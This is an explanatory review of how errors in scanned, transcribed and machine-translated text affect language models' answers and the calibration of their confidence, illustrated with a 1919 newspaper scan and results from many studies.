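# Language model confidence on scanned, transcribed and machine-translated text

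## What errors do these systems make, and how is a model's confidence measured?

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece, which lets it answer questions about a document. Often the document's text was produced by software rather than typed by a person. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts the image of a page into characters, automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts speech into words, and machine translation converts text from one language into another. The recognizer or translator is the upstream system, and the text it passes to the language model is the upstream text.

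Scanned, transcribed and machine-translated text contains errors, and some of them lead a language model to wrong answers. A wrong answer does most harm when the model is highly confident in it, because then nobody has a reason to check it. It is hard to tell how often that happens, why, and whether the confidence of the upstream system (the one that produced the text) could help, partly because most of the research doesn't measure the model's confidence (the probability it attaches to each answer). Many studies instead record how far accuracy (the share of answers that are right) falls on damaged text.

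### From source to answer

OCR software finds the blocks of print on a page image, divides them into lines and words, and picks the most likely characters for each word. It also gives each word a confidence score. ALTO, an XML format that libraries use for OCR output, can store this score with the word's coordinates, according to Dublin Core, a metadata standards body. The text a library publishes may omit the score. For example, the documentation for the Library of Congress' *Text Services* gives sample responses for the front page of a Topeka, Kansas, evening newspaper of 10 December 1919. These contain word positions and the full text as one string, but no confidence field. A language model that receives only the string gets neither the scores nor the coordinates, which would have shown which words were in the same column.

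A speech recognizer transcribes a recorded telephone call in a similar way. It computes probabilities over words or pieces of words and keeps the most likely sequence, so each word it chose had a probability and alternatives. *In Depth Analysis of the Impact of OCR Errors* (Hamdi et al., 2022) cites work from 2001 that relied on these probabilities to find names in speech transcripts. A transcript saved as plain text keeps neither the probabilities nor the alternatives.

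A machine translator turns a German letter into English one piece at a time, again with a probability at each step. Quality estimation can provide a second score by predicting how good the translation is without a human translation to compare it with. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) calls quality estimation an effective confidence signal and notes that researchers rarely report it beside the usual quality scores. The reader normally gets only the English text. If the letter arrived on paper, OCR ran first, and its scores were probably lost before translation began.

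The language model's answer then has a confidence of its own, but one that depends on the text as delivered. Asked for the figure beside the town of Hugoton on the Topeka page, a model may be 97% sure that it is 2.0. It may be quite right about the string and wrong about the newspaper. (How far the discarded upstream scores deserve trust is a separate matter.)

### Misread, misheard and mistranslated

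The Topeka page shows most of the errors OCR makes. "Cloudiness" in the forecast became "cloudincs". A table of Kansas towns with a figure beside each includes "Kllfmorth 2.(1", presumably Ellsworth, and "Pbillipnburg S.O", where the figure might have been 3.0, 5.0 or 8.0. After the last town, the text runs into the headline of an unrelated story about Mexico, in which a consular agent has become "a pent". *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024), a study of OCR errors in systems that search documents before answering, separates semantic noise, which changes what the text means, from formatting noise, which damages its structure. Scanned newspapers contain both. *Making History Readable* (2024) reports that traditional OCR has trouble placing newspaper text in the right column, and *Improving Machine-Readable Text for Newspapers in Chronicling America* (Yarasavage, 2025) also attributes errors to decayed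 newsprint, poor microfilming and tiny type.

OCR errors differ greatly from typing errors. About 80% of human misspellings are one edit away from the intended word, according to *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction* (2016), whereas OCR often swaps whole groups of letters, such as "ri" for "n" or "m" for "iii". *Estimating Post-OCR Denoising Complexity on Numerical Texts* (2023) reports that 63% of human misspellings occur in words of four letters or fewer, compared with 42.1% of OCR errors. Wrongly split or joined words make up 17% of OCR errors in a count cited by *A Simple and Practical Approach to Improve Misspellings in OCR Text* (2021). OCR errors also repeat, because they depend on the typeface, the condition of the paper and the OCR engine. For example, software can mistake the long s in old German print for an f or an l on every page of a book. An experiment that imitates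 OCR by altering letters at random therefore tests something rather different from OCR.

The most important distinction for confidence is whether an error is visible in the text. *Survey of Post-OCR Processing Approaches* (Nguyen, Jatowt and colleagues, 2021) defines a non-word error as one that produces a string outside the dictionary, and a real-word error as one that produces a genuine word in the wrong place. Slightly broader terms suit all three upstream systems: a visible error leaves obvious damage, such as "cloudincs" or a broken line, while a fluent error leaves plausible text. Numbers are the worst case in OCR, because changing one digit nearly always gives another valid number. A reader can see that something is wrong with "S.O", but "Hugoton 2.0" looks clean, and no one can tell from the string alone whether the newspaper printed 2.0 or 3.0.

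Speech recognizers mostly choose among real words, so their errors tend to be fluent. A textbook example is transcribing "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach", which sounds almost the same. That error is harmless because it is absurd, but transcribing "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams" is plausible and can cause harm. Recognizers also drop short words, and losing a "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while leaving it grammatical. Some newer recognizers, including OpenAI's Whisper, generate text much as a language model does and can add phrases that nobody spoke, typically during silence or noise.

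Translation errors are even harder to notice, because the output usually reads well even when the content is wrong. The German word "Schloss" means a castle or a lock, and if a translator picks the wrong one, nothing in the English shows the mistake. Machine translation also loses names, in a way that an example from *MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. The paper quotes a sentence about a delegation to the Tagsatzung, the diet of the old Swiss Confederation. Its English version has "legislative mission" in one place and "parliamentary delegation" in another, and calls the canton of Zurich "the Zurich state". Each phrase reads acceptably, but a question about the Tagsatzung no longer has anything to match.

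### Counting the errors

The character error rate (CER) of a recognized text is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct it, divided by the number of characters in the correct version. The word error rate (WER) is the same calculation with words.

A line in the Topeka forecast should read "Thursday increasing cloudiness and warmer.", which has five words and 42 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. OCR produced "Thurs day increasing cloudincs and warmer." Removing the stray space takes one edit and repairing "cloudincs" takes two, so the CER is 3/42, or 7.1%. At the word level, "Thurs" and "cloudincs" need replacing and "day" needs deleting, so the WER is 3/5, or 60%.

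Any reader can still work out the forecast. Suppose the upstream text had instead been "Thursday decreasing cloudiness and warmer." Two characters and one word are wrong, so the CER drops to 4.8% and the WER to 20%. This text scores better on both measures, but it reverses the forecast. Neither rate measures whether an error is visible or fluent, so neither is enough on its own to predict how often a language model will be confidently wrong.

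Character error rate (CER) and word error rate (WER) can also diverge, depending on how errors are spread across words. Hamdi and colleagues made clean page images from modern news text, damaged them in controlled ways and ran Tesseract, an open-source OCR engine, on the results. In English, light ink spots gave a CER of 3.6% and a WER of 21.8%, while light blurring gave a much higher CER, 6.3%, but a slightly lower WER, 20.0%. On real historical material, Piryani and colleagues report a mean CER of 9.9% and WER of 25.9% for English, and 5.2% and 19.0% for French. Their German figures, 28.2% and 87.1%, are somewhat suspect because the German text used as the correct version was itself full of OCR errors, and native speakers rated the correctness of the German answers 1.59 out of 5.

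The same rate has been used for longer on speech. Hamdi and colleagues cite a finding from 2000 that a name-recognition system's F-score, an accuracy measure, fell by about 8 points at a WER of 15%. Like the error rates above, that result doesn't measure confidence.

### Three sources of answer confidence

*A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes the three main ways researchers measure a language model's confidence in its answers, along with several variants.

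A model computes token probabilities as it generates an answer. Each token (a word or part of a word) gets a probability based on the input and the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers tend to score lower merely because they have more tokens, so it is common to take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. For example, two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 have a product of 0.72 and a length-normalized score of about 0.85. Many commercial models reveal few or none of these probabilities. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that training on human ratings also skews them. If a model reasons in writing first and that reasoning already contains "the answer should be C", the probability of the final "C" mostly reflects copying.

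A simpler measure is stated confidence, where the prompt asks the model for a number. This works with any model, though the wording of the request affects the result and the numbers are coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. On questions about human lifespans, 91.4% of the estimates from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for models trained to reason at length.

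The third way to measure confidence is agreement among repeated samples. If the model is asked the same question ten times and eight answers match, the confidence is 0.8. Someone has to decide what counts as a match, since "10 December" and "December 10" are the same answer written differently, and each extra sample takes more compute. With upstream text, a misread page affects all ten samples, so they can agree on a wrong answer.

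The three measures of confidence can disagree, so a finding about one may not hold for another. For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, Michael and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and were usually a little less accurate.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, when that is positive. Because positive and negative gaps can cancel in an average, most studies also report the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

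ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 with confidence 0.95 and 20 with confidence 0.60. If 68 of the 80 are right, their accuracy is 0.85, a gap of 0.10. If 12 of the 20 are right, their accuracy is 0.60 and there is no gap. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08. Overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, is also 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08.

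Now suppose the model gets the same questions with OCR text, and misreadings turn ten of the 68 confident right answers into wrong ones while the confidence numbers stay the same. Accuracy in the top bin falls to 58 out of 80, the gap there grows to 0.225, and the ECE rises to 0.18. A study that measured only accuracy would show a loss of ten points, but not that all ten new errors are among the answers a user is most inclined to accept.

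ECE has two known faults. Its value depends on the choice of bins, and a model can score near zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, which is calibrated but useless for finding the errors. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), does not reward this in the same way. AUROC directly measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The original 100 answers score 0.625, since 12 of the 20 wrong ones are in the high-confidence group. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to each leaves it unchanged.

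Selective answering uses the ranking by accepting answers above a confidence threshold and sending the rest to a person or a second check. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. In the example, accepting everything gives a risk of 20%, while a threshold of 0.9 gives a coverage of 80% and a risk of 15%. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold, and the area under it summarizes the trade-off in one number, where lower is better. Here the area is about 0.155 (breaking ties at random), compared with 0.20 for confidence that carries no information and 0.021 for a perfect ordering of these answers. Some studies instead plot accuracy against the share rejected, which presents the same information.

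All of these measures require someone or something to judge whether each answer is correct, and that judgment can be unreliable. In an example from Piryani and colleagues, a model was asked who read out the delegation's report. It answered "Bürgermeistet Mousson", copying an OCR error for "Bürgermeister" (mayor), and they count the answer as incorrect. A more lenient grader would accept the misspelling. A stricter one would notice that, according to the German text, Mousson only made some accompanying remarks, a mistake the model could have made on a clean page. Identifying which errors the OCR caused requires also running the model on corrected text.

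### How calibrated are models on clean text?

Developers rarely publish calibration figures for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) is an outside study close to the setting of interest, because the models had to answer from documents. It gave them a folder of synthetic financial documents and asked 41 questions, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant files, the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were correct. All 123 answers fell in the top confidence band, so its ECE was about 0.16. Anthropic's Fable 5 answered 89.4% correctly, and its ECE, calculated from the published bands, was roughly 0.05. Among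 its answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more, confidence averaged 94.5% and accuracy was 94.8%. The set of questions was small, and the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the true overconfidence is probably smaller. The difference between the two models still looks too large to be explained by these grading errors.

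Newer models are not necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some deliberately unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, among the most recent Google models in the test, scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 expected from random guessing at 25% confidence.

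Difficulty affects the gap between confidence and accuracy at least as much as the choice of model does. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. It gave an average chance of 61.7% and settled 10.3%, though choosing problems the model was optimistic about is bound to widen the gap. Across the more ordinary tests of Michael and colleagues, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. GPT-4o was overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where it stated 86% confidence and got 36% right, but underconfident on questions about a reading passage, where it stated 79% and got 93% right.

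The reading passages are the closer comparison for a model working from a transcript or a scanned page, and ten of the eleven models were underconfident on them. o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was underconfident by 22 points. If its confidence stayed the same, a model like that could lose a good deal of accuracy to errors in its input text before it became overconfident on average. GPT-5.6-sol was not underconfident on the financial documents, so any similar loss of accuracy there would show up as overconfidence.

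## Why would a model be confident in an answer built on a misread word?

Someone who asks a language model for the total on a scanned invoice wants to know how likely the answer is to match the paper, but the model receives only the text extracted from the scan. It can estimate p(answer | text it received), while the user needs p(answer | page), or p(answer | recording) if the source was speech. These probabilities are almost equal when the text is certainly right, but they can differ a lot when it may be wrong, even if the model is perfectly calibrated on clean documents.

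A standard rule of probability connects them. Let x be the source (the page or recording), t a text that it might really contain, and a an answer. Then:

p(a|x) = Σ p(t|x) p(a|t)

The probability that an answer is right is the average of its probability of being right under each possible text, weighted by the probability that the text is the true one. The weights have to come from the upstream system, and the probabilities being averaged from the language model. A model that receives a single string in effect gives it a weight of 1 and every other reading a weight of 0.

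The formula assumes that the readings in the sum cover everything the source might say, and that the answer depends on the source only through its true text. The second assumption fails if the question is about a speaker's tone. The formula also assumes that both factors are calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that calibration is a property of many answers together, not of any single one. Real scores are rarely that well calibrated, so the formula is more useful for showing what goes wrong than for computing an exact number.

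### When doubt about the text matters

Suppose OCR software reads an invoice total as 1,850 with probability 0.7 and as 1,350 with probability 0.3, and passes only the more likely reading to the language model. The model answers 1,850 with a confidence of 0.98, which is reasonable because the text it received is clear. But the answer is wrong if the page says 1,350, so the probability that it is right is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.686, or about 69%. The model is overconfident by 29 percentage points even though it made no error in interpreting the text.

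Now suppose a model is asked who wrote a book whose title is hard to read on a catalogue card. The OCR software outputs "Pickwick Papcrs" and gives "Pickwick Papers" a probability of 0.6 and "Pickwick Paper" 0.4. With either reading, the model would answer Dickens with 0.95 confidence. The combined confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.95, so doubt about the title makes no difference. Multiplying the two confidences, 0.6 × 0.95, would wrongly give 0.57 and might send a good answer for review.

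With two readings, the true probability falls below the model's figure by the probability of the second reading times the difference it makes to the answer. That is 0.3 × 0.98 for the invoice and 0.4 × 0 for the book. A low score on a word is therefore a reason for concern only if another reading of that word would change the answer. (Ways of merging the two scores in practice come later.)

Speech researchers used rough versions of this sum long before large language models. *End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (2022) describes voice-command systems that kept the recognizer's best few transcripts, one of which accepted a concept if it appeared in more than 30% of them. Other systems used word confusion networks, which store the alternatives for each word with their scores. *Mitigating Noisy Inputs for Question Answering* (2019) reports that giving less weight to words with low recognizer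 confidence improved accuracy on short spoken quiz questions.

### The missing information

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, expresses the information about the right answer lost in transcribing speech as I(A;Y) − I(T;Y). A is the audio, T is the transcript, Y is the right answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The difference can't be negative, because a recognizer that only has the audio can't add information about the answer. In one of Billa's examples, the question mentions a mountie at a subway, but the recognizer transcribes "mountie" as "Amante". This removes the only clue to Canada, and the model answers New York City instead of Toronto.

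Misheard words often make little or no difference to a language model's answer. Billa ran two versions of the Whisper recognizer, one much smaller and less accurate than the other, and gave the transcripts to the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B. On tasks such as sorting news stories by topic, the answers from the two sets of transcripts agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). However, the speech was synthetic and clear, and the experiment measured the model's answers, not its confidence.

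Training the model to expect errors would fix its average overconfidence but not its ranking of answers. If it learned that 7% of clean-looking totals in OCR text are misread, it could lower its confidence in all of them by that much, but it still couldn't tell which were more likely to be wrong. Suppose the OCR software gave 80 totals a 99% chance of being right and 20 others a 70% chance, and all 100 look equally clean as text. About 93% are right overall. A model that sees only the text can't pick out the more reliable totals, so if it accepts 80 answers, about 93% of them will be right. With the software's scores, it could accept the better 80 and be right 99% of the time.

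*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of models that choose between fixed options, proves that the input limits accuracy among accepted answers, and that no threshold or rescaling of the confidence can raise that limit. Extra information about the case can raise it, as can asking a less precise question. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about software built from several components, where oversight at the end cannot restore a signal lost between two components.

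### Visible and fluent errors

A visible error at least gives the model a reason to doubt the text. The newspaper cannot have printed "Cloudincs", so the model has to work out the original word, and some doubt about that repair can carry through to the answer. For the Topeka entry "Pbillipnburg S.O", a well-calibrated model might put about a third on each of 3.0, 5.0 and 8.0. In effect, it sums over the possible readings itself, weighting them using the text alone because it has no image.

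A fluent error gives it nothing of the kind. Take two invoices, one that really says 1,850 and one that says 1,350 but went through OCR badly. If the rest of the text matches, the model receives the same string twice and must compute the same confidence twice. This holds for token probabilities, for stated confidence and, apart from random variation, for agreement among samples. The same happens with speech. In *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken questions in Telugu, a recognizer replaced the word for ringworm with a similar-sounding but unrelated word, and the model's answer changed from "fungus" to "heat". (That study scored the answers and did not measure confidence.)

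The rest of the text can expose a fluent error. If the items on an invoice add up to 1,350, a total of 1,850 looks wrong, and if a page is full of garbled words, its numbers may be wrong too, even if they look clean. The error may also conflict with what the model learned in training. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, changed facts in documents and checked whether models repeated them. One document gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine as 30 mg, while GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document. It accepted an altered figure of 45 mg but rejected 300 mg. Across the test, when the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Models also followed the document more often when they had been less confident in their own answer.

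This suggests that background knowledge is a weak defence against OCR errors, and a model has no background knowledge of what a stranger paid for office chairs. Newer results don't look much better. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which reran *ClashEval*, a model that just read the document answered 80% of the questions with altered documents and got 84% of those answers wrong.

Even a contradiction doesn't always lower a model's confidence. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that misleading documents could lead a model to replace right answers with wrong ones and give them with high certainty. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupted some of the inputs to a question so that different media contradicted each other. Gemini 2.5's accuracy dropped from 96.5% to 70.5%, but its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. Neither experiment used OCR or speech-recognition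 errors, but both suggest that a model may not report less confidence even when it could notice a contradiction.

### How better recognizers make errors harder to see

A recognizer has to balance two things, how well a candidate text fits the image or sound and how likely that text is as language:

p(t|x) ∝ p(x|t) p(t)

When the print is faint, several texts fit about equally well, so the second factor, p(t), determines the choice. This usually improves accuracy, but the wrong guesses tend to be real words in plausible sentences. The stronger the recognizer's built-in language model, the more often it turns a visible error into a fluent one. It also cleans up the neighbouring words, which removes the reader's hint that the page was in bad condition.

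Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* with DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a page image and has a language model reconstruct the text. They printed deliberately wrong words on clear pages. DeepSeek-OCR turned "ayreadl" into "already" and "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", into "expected". It also read "Squeaker" as "Square". On pages of random letters, its precision in the most compressed mode was 20%, compared with 88% on ordinary text. PaddleOCR, which recognizes characters more directly, lost only 4.9 points. Random letters are an extreme test, and in DeepSeek-OCR's least compressed mode its precision was still 62%.

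Real pages show a smaller difference in the same direction. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared five vision-language models (language models that also take images) with two traditional OCR engines on old Greek and Arabic books. They counted how many misread words had become other real words:

| | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language models, pooled | 27.2% | 44.5% |
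| Tesseract | 21.2% | 34.3% |
| Kraken | 17.1% | 21.9% |

The individual models varied a lot, and one, LightOnOCR, was slightly below Kraken in Greek. *LinguDistill* (2026) provides more direct evidence of the cause. It strengthened the language ability of a small vision-language model, which then misread some non-words as real words, although its earlier version had transcribed those non-words correctly.

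In speech recognition, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, give the example of "dinosaur" becoming "diamond sword". They also show that wholesale invention was rare in the two recognizers they tested. Of 301 transcripts that an automatic check had flagged as unlike the correct text, only nine were fluent sentences on a different subject. Most were small slips such as "pay" for "paid", which are fluent errors too, though usually harmless. (Text invented by image-reading models is a subject for later.)

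### Can the model repair the damage?

The strongest counterargument is that language models are very good at reading damaged text. They use the surrounding words to recover what was meant, and they may detect to some extent that the text is damaged. If so, an upstream error need not lead to a wrong answer, and one that does might still lower the model's confidence.

Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, put typing errors into 384 multiple-choice questions and tested eleven models of up to 20 billion parameters. Replacing words with others that sound the same, a kind of fluent error, lowered average accuracy by only about 0.004. Swapping or replacing keystrokes, which often produced nonsense, lowered it more. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that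 larger models kept more of their accuracy as typos accumulated. Neither study measured confidence.

The Japanese result is weak evidence that fluent errors are the less dangerous kind, because the answer options stayed free of errors and some of the word pairs were close in meaning, such as two words that both mean roughly "answer". A wrong word that leaves the question intact is another Pickwick case. A model can recover from a misread word when the surrounding text largely determines the right one, or when the question doesn't depend on it. Totals, dates, doses and surnames are much harder to recover because the rest of a document usually does little to determine them, and they are often what people ask about.

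Models' hidden states (the numbers they compute on the way to an answer) carry a signal that the text is damaged. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Korean typos shift these states in a distinct direction, whether or not the answer is right. This leaves open whether the shift affects the confidence a model reports.

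### Does confidence react?

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, come closest to testing this. They swapped characters in 400 school mathematics problems and measured confidence from token probabilities, normalized for length. Their main model was LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a hidden answer over several steps instead of writing from left to right. A simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states could tell damaged problems from clean ones almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.996). Yet the model's average confidence only fell from 98.8% to 98.2%, while its accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3%. Its overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew from about 43 points to 61.

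A visible error can lower confidence, but it doesn't always. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the model silently repairs the problem and is then confident in its answer to the repaired version. To test this, they had LLaDA rewrite the damaged problems it had got wrong, then solve its own rewrites. It repeated its original wrong answer 27% of the time, which is consistent with silent repair, and reached the right answer 23% of the time. In about half the cases it gave a third answer, so silent repair is probably only part of the explanation.

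Ordinary left-to-right models did somewhat better, though not well. The AUROC of Llama 3 8B's confidence was 0.741 on clean problems and 0.628 on damaged ones, compared with 0.666 and 0.575 for LLaDA. Llama answered 31.5% of the damaged problems correctly, and its average confidence was about 0.90 when right and 0.89 when wrong. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and the largest current ones may behave differently.

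Agreement among samples worked much better. Comparing ten extra answers from LLaDA raised the AUROC on damaged problems to 0.842, perhaps because the model repaired the same damage differently each time. A misread number that looks clean, such as 1,850, has no visible damage to repair, so this advantage should mostly disappear.

Although the classifier detected damaged text well, it was close to chance at identifying wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.548 or lower. A model's stated confidence may be no more informative. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that in small models such as Qwen2.5-3B, the circuits that produce the stated confidence respond to the answer the model has chosen, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

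None of these experiments separates fluent errors from visible ones. Yadav and colleagues did split their damaged mathematics problems by whether every number was intact, and a changed number is usually a fluent error. Confidence was about equally poor at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.550 where the numbers were intact and 0.564 where at least one had changed. But both groups also contained garbled words, and the paper gives no average confidence for either. With real human misspellings, which left all the numbers intact, the AUROC was 0.633, not far below the figure for undamaged problems.

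Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would put a non-word and a wrong real word in the same place in the same document and compare the model's confidence. If the argument about missing information is right, the model should be about as confident with the wrong real word as with the clean page whenever the rest of the text gives no hint of the error.

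## How do errors in scanned text affect answers and confidence?

In a typical study of scanned text, a language model answers the same questions about OCR text and a corrected version, and researchers compare its accuracy on the two. The drop in accuracy on the OCR text roughly indicates how much overconfidence could grow if the model's confidence stayed the same, but few studies record whether it does.

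### The same questions on raw and corrected text

MultiOCR-QA, the dataset that Piryani and colleagues built from old newspapers, books and manuscripts, makes the comparison most directly. Each passage comes as raw OCR output and as corrected text. The dataset has about 60,000 questions with short factual answers, most of which a language model wrote from the corrected text. Six open models from 2024 answered with each version as context. The main score, "Contains", is the percentage of responses that include the correct answer word for word. It changed as follows from corrected to raw text:

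| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.4 → 48.7 | 54.8 → 43.0 | 15.9 → 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 → 52.0 | 51.4 → 41.3 | 15.4 → 5.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 53.2 → 49.2 | 52.6 → 42.1 | 11.6 → 4.5 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 57.9 → 51.4 | 48.3 → 39.0 | 11.2 → 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.4 → 48.8 | 54.0 → 43.2 | 17.7 → 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.0 → 54.3 | 57.6 → 46.1 | 16.4 → 6.5 |

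That is a relative loss of 8–15% in English, about 20% in French and 59–66% in German. The losses on other metrics were very different. Exact match, which requires the response to be the reference answer and nothing else, fell by 16–24% in English and 6–28% in French. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts using numerical representations of their words, fell by at most 5% in English and 2% in French, probably because a response with one wrong name or digit still closely resembles the right one. Contains also counts answers that copy a misspelling from the page as wrong, which slightly exaggerates the damage. Piryani and colleagues did not record confidence.

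The German figures are weak evidence because of the faulty reference text and the correctness rating of 1.59 out of 5 mentioned earlier. Native speakers rated the questions' relevance at only 1.64, and no model scored above 18 even with the corrected text. The German loss of 7 to 11 percentage points was no worse than the French loss of 9 to 12. It looks large in relative terms because the German scores started so low.

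It is odd that the models lost more in French than in English, since the French text had about half the character error rate. One reason may be that French answers were longer, at about three words instead of two, which gives an error more chances to spoil the match. Another is that GPT-3.5, not a person, had corrected most of the English text. For 513 English questions, people had corrected the text by hand, and there Gemma 2 27B's Contains score fell from 58.1 to 46.2, a loss of 20% instead of 8%. Those pages may have been in worse condition, but a flawed reference text would also hide some of the damage. (The same 513 questions served for an experiment in correcting the text first, which comes later.)

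With Gemma 2 27B, Piryani and colleagues also compared passages by how many substitutions, deletions and insertions they contained. In English and French, BERTScore fell most steeply as substitutions increased. Deletions did less harm until there were many of them, and insertions had little effect except at high levels. The paper contradicts itself on German, describing substitutions as less disruptive in one place and particularly harmful in another. A passage with many substitutions usually has many other errors too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of each type. Still, substitutions are the errors most likely to turn one valid number into another, so it would make sense if they were the hardest to recover from.

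### Searching scanned documents

An archive is usually too large for a model to read in full, so retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches for relevant passages and gives only those to the model. An OCR error can cause the search to miss the right passage, or it can corrupt the text the model reads.

*OCR Hinders RAG* measured how OCR errors affect search and answers, using 8,498 questions about 8,561 page images, from textbooks and contracts to newspapers. Two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, answered the questions and were scored on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. The whole system scored 36.1 with perfect text and 31.1 with the best OCR software tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a loss of 14%. The score for how much of the evidence the search found fell from 70.0 to 59.2. When the models were given the right page without a search, their F1 still fell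 from 43.9 to 37.5.

The researchers produced semantic noise by damaging page images until annotators could no longer tell them from naturally worn ones, then running three OCR systems on them. They produced formatting noise by altering the formatting of correct text. Severe semantic noise cut performance by nearly half for most search methods and models. Formatting noise had little effect on questions about plain text, but on questions about tables, formulas and charts it reduced performance by up to 12.7% in search and 9.1% in answering.

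Even small models could often use damaged text. About half of Qwen2 7B's correct answers came from passages with OCR errors. The much larger Qwen2 72B answered correctly from damaged text in a further 9.4% of cases with formatting noise, but only a further 3.5% with semantic noise. A larger model can make better sense of a badly laid out table, but it can't recover a number that is no longer in the text.

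*Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025) sorted 4,196 US Department of Energy documents into four levels of damage and asked about 42,000 questions. Search got worse as damage increased. The right document was in the top five results 64% of the time for digital originals and 59% for nearly illegible pages. Answer quality showed no clear decline. Despite the study's size, this is weak evidence that damage doesn't affect answers, because fewer than 1% of answers matched the reference exactly at any level. Llama 3.3, which reads only text, wrote the questions and reference answers, so they were presumably based on OCR output that had its own errors.

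Deshpande, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Beyond OCR Noise*, built a similar system for about 200,000 pages from the legislature of Punjab, India, in Hindi, Punjabi and English. Before answering, a language model judges whether the retrieved text is sufficient, and if it isn't, the system rewrites the query and searches again. This judgement is a crude form of confidence, but the evaluation covers only character recognition, search and answer F1, not how often the judgement was correct. Neither study measured answer confidence.

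### When good OCR leads to bad answers

Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* that good OCR does not guarantee good answers. They ran ten OCR systems on 570 documents of eleven difficult types, such as very long receipts, watermarked pages and tables split across pages. They kept the rest of the pipeline the same, with OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) answering from the retrieved text, and measured only accuracy.

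Comparing OCR accuracy with answer accuracy for each type of document gave four regimes. Averages for some of the types show the pattern:

| Regime | Document type | OCR accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | Varied fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Model compensates | Watermarks | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Model compensates | Busy backgrounds | 77.4% | 88.7% |
| Both low | Historical books | 42.8% | 50.2% |
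| Both low | Very wide pages | 28.1% | 49.1% |
| OCR blind spot | Meaningful formatting | 82.9% | 53.0% |

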